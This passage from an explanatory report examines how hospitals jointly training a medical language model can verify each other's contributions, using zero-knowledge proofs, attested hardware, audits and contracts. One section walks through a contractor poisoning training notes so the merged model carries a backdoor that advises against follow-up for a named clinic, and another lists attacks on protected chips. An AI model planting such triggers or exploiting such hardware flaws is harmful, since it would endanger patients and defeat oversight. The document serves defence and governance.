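| A finished model's score on chosen text (zkLLMPoT, 2026) | Language models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds |

The zkLoRA times include the commitments, which took longer to compute than the proofs. Checking a proof took less than four seconds. All the work ran on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

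Hospital E needs 1,000 steps for one pass over 50,000 notes. Proving that pass for the 3-billion-parameter model would take about 160 days on one processor if proving time rises in proportion to the number of notes, or just over three days if a batch of 50 notes takes no longer to prove than a single note. The actual time is probably between the two, and Hospital A would need eight times as long. Several processors could share the work, since E can prove different steps separately once it has saved the weights.

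A proof of differentially private training, like the one in the second row of the table, could show that a hospital applied the clipping and noise. Such proofs take around 100 hours for a small image task, so they are far from practical for a large language model.

Liang and colleagues consider proofs of full training too computationally demanding to be practical for language models, so they instead prove a model's score on a test. The contributor commits to its finished weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. It then computes a score on those texts and proves that the committed weights produced it. Because the weights are already fixed, the contributor cannot tune the model to pass. The times in the table cover the main operations of the network, not a complete audit.

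This method lets the agency test Hospital E's model without seeing its weights, which would ease the conflict between testing and secrecy. Like any behavioural test, it can miss unknown triggers. It also allows membership inference, because an auditor who holds the discharge note of E's patient could submit that note and look for an unusually low error. E should therefore agree to prove only average scores over many texts.

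### Hardware that reports which program it runs

Attested hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signed statement from a chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the main components. If the hospitals used such a machine for merging, the process would run as follows:

1. The hospitals agree on a merging program and compute its fingerprint.
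2. The machine loads the program into an isolated environment. The processor encrypts that environment's memory with keys that the machine's operator does not have.
3. The hardware measures the loaded program and signs the measurement. The manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
4. Each hospital checks the signature and compares the measurement with the agreed fingerprint.
5. If they match, the hospital releases the key to its encrypted contribution, and only that program can use it.

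The program can then compare the contributions, take medians, scan for triggers, and test versions that leave out one hospital, all of which secure aggregation prevents. The agency sees only the agreed results. The hospitals must read the program's code before they approve it, because even a program that printed every contribution in full would pass attestation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's technology, explains that attestation shows what code the machine loaded, not whether the code is correct.

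A hospital can also train inside attested hardware, which supports the claim about its training with a small fraction of the computation a zero-knowledge proof requires. Asad and Grunseid, both of Confidential.ai, tested one machine with protection on and off. It had eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are current-generation AI accelerators.

| Work | Slowdown with protection |
|---|---|
| Running a finished model, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
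| Running a finished model, standard software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight processors, standard 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight processors, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The slowdown in training came entirely from encrypting the traffic between processors. This encryption should slow merging very little, because the encrypted link carries about 10 gigabytes per second and would load five 16-gigabyte models in about eight seconds. The study covered one machine and did not test whether the protection works. Training across several machines would probably slow down more, because the protection blocks the fast direct connection between their processors.

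### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip and its physical location. Researchers have recently extracted secrets from several kinds of protected hardware, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describe.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to the machine's memory, to install a device | Secrecy of the isolated environment; on Intel's system, also the key behind its attestations |
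| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to the machine's memory, to install a device | Secrecy of the isolated environment |
| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors (2026) | Software only | Secrecy of the root value behind the chip's attestation key |

Leaking an attestation key is worse than leaking one hospital's model. Whoever holds the key could sign a false statement that the approved program is running in a protected environment, and all five hospitals might then release their contributions.

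The chipmakers' security models exclude sophisticated physical attacks. AMD assumes that whoever houses the machine will not physically tamper with it, but does not trust the software that company runs around the isolated environment. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a similar exclusion for Nvidia's processors. According to *TEE Anchor*, fixing the main cause of the two physical attacks requires changes to the hardware.

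The hospitals should therefore choose carefully where to put the machine. If the health agency keeps it in its own server room, the party they want protection from has physical access to it. A well-guarded commercial data centre whose operator has no stake in the project is a better choice. The problem is harder when Hospital E trains on its own protected machine to prove its honesty, because a dishonest E could tamper with the hardware. In that case, attestation is more convincing protection against a remote intruder than against E itself.

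The hospitals can also combine methods. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a design in which the banks use secure aggregation and the aggregation server runs in attested hardware. If someone breaks into the hardware, the masks from secure aggregation still hide the separate contributions. But the masks also hide the contributions from the program inside the hardware, so it can no longer compare or test them.

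### When every proof succeeds and the data are false

Suppose a contractor who labels Hospital E's notes plants 250 false notes without anyone else at the hospital knowing. Each note names a certain clinic and carries the label "no follow-up needed".

E commits to its 50,000 notes, including the false ones, and trains on them with the agreed program on attested hardware, which signs the correct measurement. E's zero-knowledge proof succeeds because every step follows from the committed notes, and its range proof succeeds because the update is of normal size. E signs the update, and the agency correctly adds it to the others. This happens in every round of federated averaging, and E's training strengthens the backdoor each time. The final merged model advises against follow-up whenever a note names the clinic.

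None of the proofs was wrong. Together they established that

finished weights = agreed training (starting weights, committed notes)

The contractor changed the notes, and the equation still holds. A faster proof system or a more secure chip would give the same result.

Earlier commitments would catch some tampering. If E's record system committed to each note on the day a doctor wrote it, any later change to the text would cause a mismatch. This would not expose a note that was false from the start, or a wrong label that the contractor added as part of the job.

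Auditors can also compare a random sample of notes and labels with the original patient files. The false notes make up 0.5% of E's collection, so a sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the auditors must still recognise it as false. At Hospital A, the same 250 notes would be one in 1,600, and the auditors would need to check about 4,800 notes for the same chance. If the number of poisoned notes matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, larger hospitals need larger audits for the same protection.

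### What a verified record adds

Verification still makes an incident easier to investigate. If the merged model misbehaves and E has a valid proof of training, investigators can rule out altered weights and focus on E's notes, the starting model and the other hospitals. Signatures also protect E from blame if someone else replaces its file.

Under secure aggregation, the agency never sees the hospitals' individual contributions, but it can keep their commitments to them. After an incident, an investigator can ask hospital E to open its commitment and reveal what it sent. The commitment is binding, so E cannot substitute a clean contribution. E can still refuse or claim to have lost the file, so the hospitals need a contract that specifies what happens in either case.

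A verified record also helps the hospitals remove a bad contribution. If the agency repeats a one-shot merge without that contribution, anyone with access to the other four signed models can confirm that nothing else changed. In federated averaging, the hospitals can return to the last merged model made before the false notes entered and retrain from there. Ellrott and colleagues recommend testing this rollback in advance. Rollback works only if the agency has kept the earlier models and the signed records show when E's data changed.

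### Contracts, audits and named responsibility

Published accounts of working health federations mostly describe agreements, reviews and access rules. NCI's *Federated Learning* page describes a member agreement and a transactional agreement for its network of cancer centres, with bylaws still in preparation. The network also writes model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model's purpose, data requirements, performance and privacy protection.

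*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (2026), which draws on the early work of that network, bases the level of security review on the risk of the data and the model. When both risks are high, institutions must vet administrators closely, give each user as little access as possible, and use homomorphic encryption, differential privacy or both. The framework's risk matrix includes neither training proofs nor attested hardware. It treats a malicious insider at a medical centre as unlikely and gives more weight to the risk from external partners. It also identifies a lack of shared accountability between institutions, which signed records could partly address.

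STRONG-AYA, a network that studies cancer in adolescents and young adults, has agreements covering the consortium, data access and its technical services. According to *A Blueprint for National and International Healthcare Data Ecosystems*, researchers must define their analyses in advance and publish the code. Anyone can then inspect the code, and attestation could add evidence that it was the code that ran.

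Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, report that a network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries spent months developing a common model and a code of conduct, and that every model update needed a security review. They describe current European arrangements for joint legal responsibility as fragile and likely to hold only until someone tests them.

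Contracts can address the one claim that no proof covers, which is that E's notes are accurate and correctly labelled. The five hospitals can require E to document who wrote and labelled each note, let auditors compare samples with the original files, and pay for damage caused by careless labelling. These terms give E a reason to supervise its contractor, but they may not deter the contractor or an outside intruder. Auditors can also miss false notes outside their sample.

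The aggregator needs the same attention. In *Anonymization, accountability, and access*, an interview study of federated health networks, one participant recalled that lawyers in different countries took a long time to approve an agreement because of concerns about access to the central node and the responsibility of its hosts, rather than about the participating sites. If the five hospitals use attested hardware, their contract should name who is responsible for the merging program, who is responsible for the machine's physical security, and who must tell the hospitals when researchers break the security of that type of chip.
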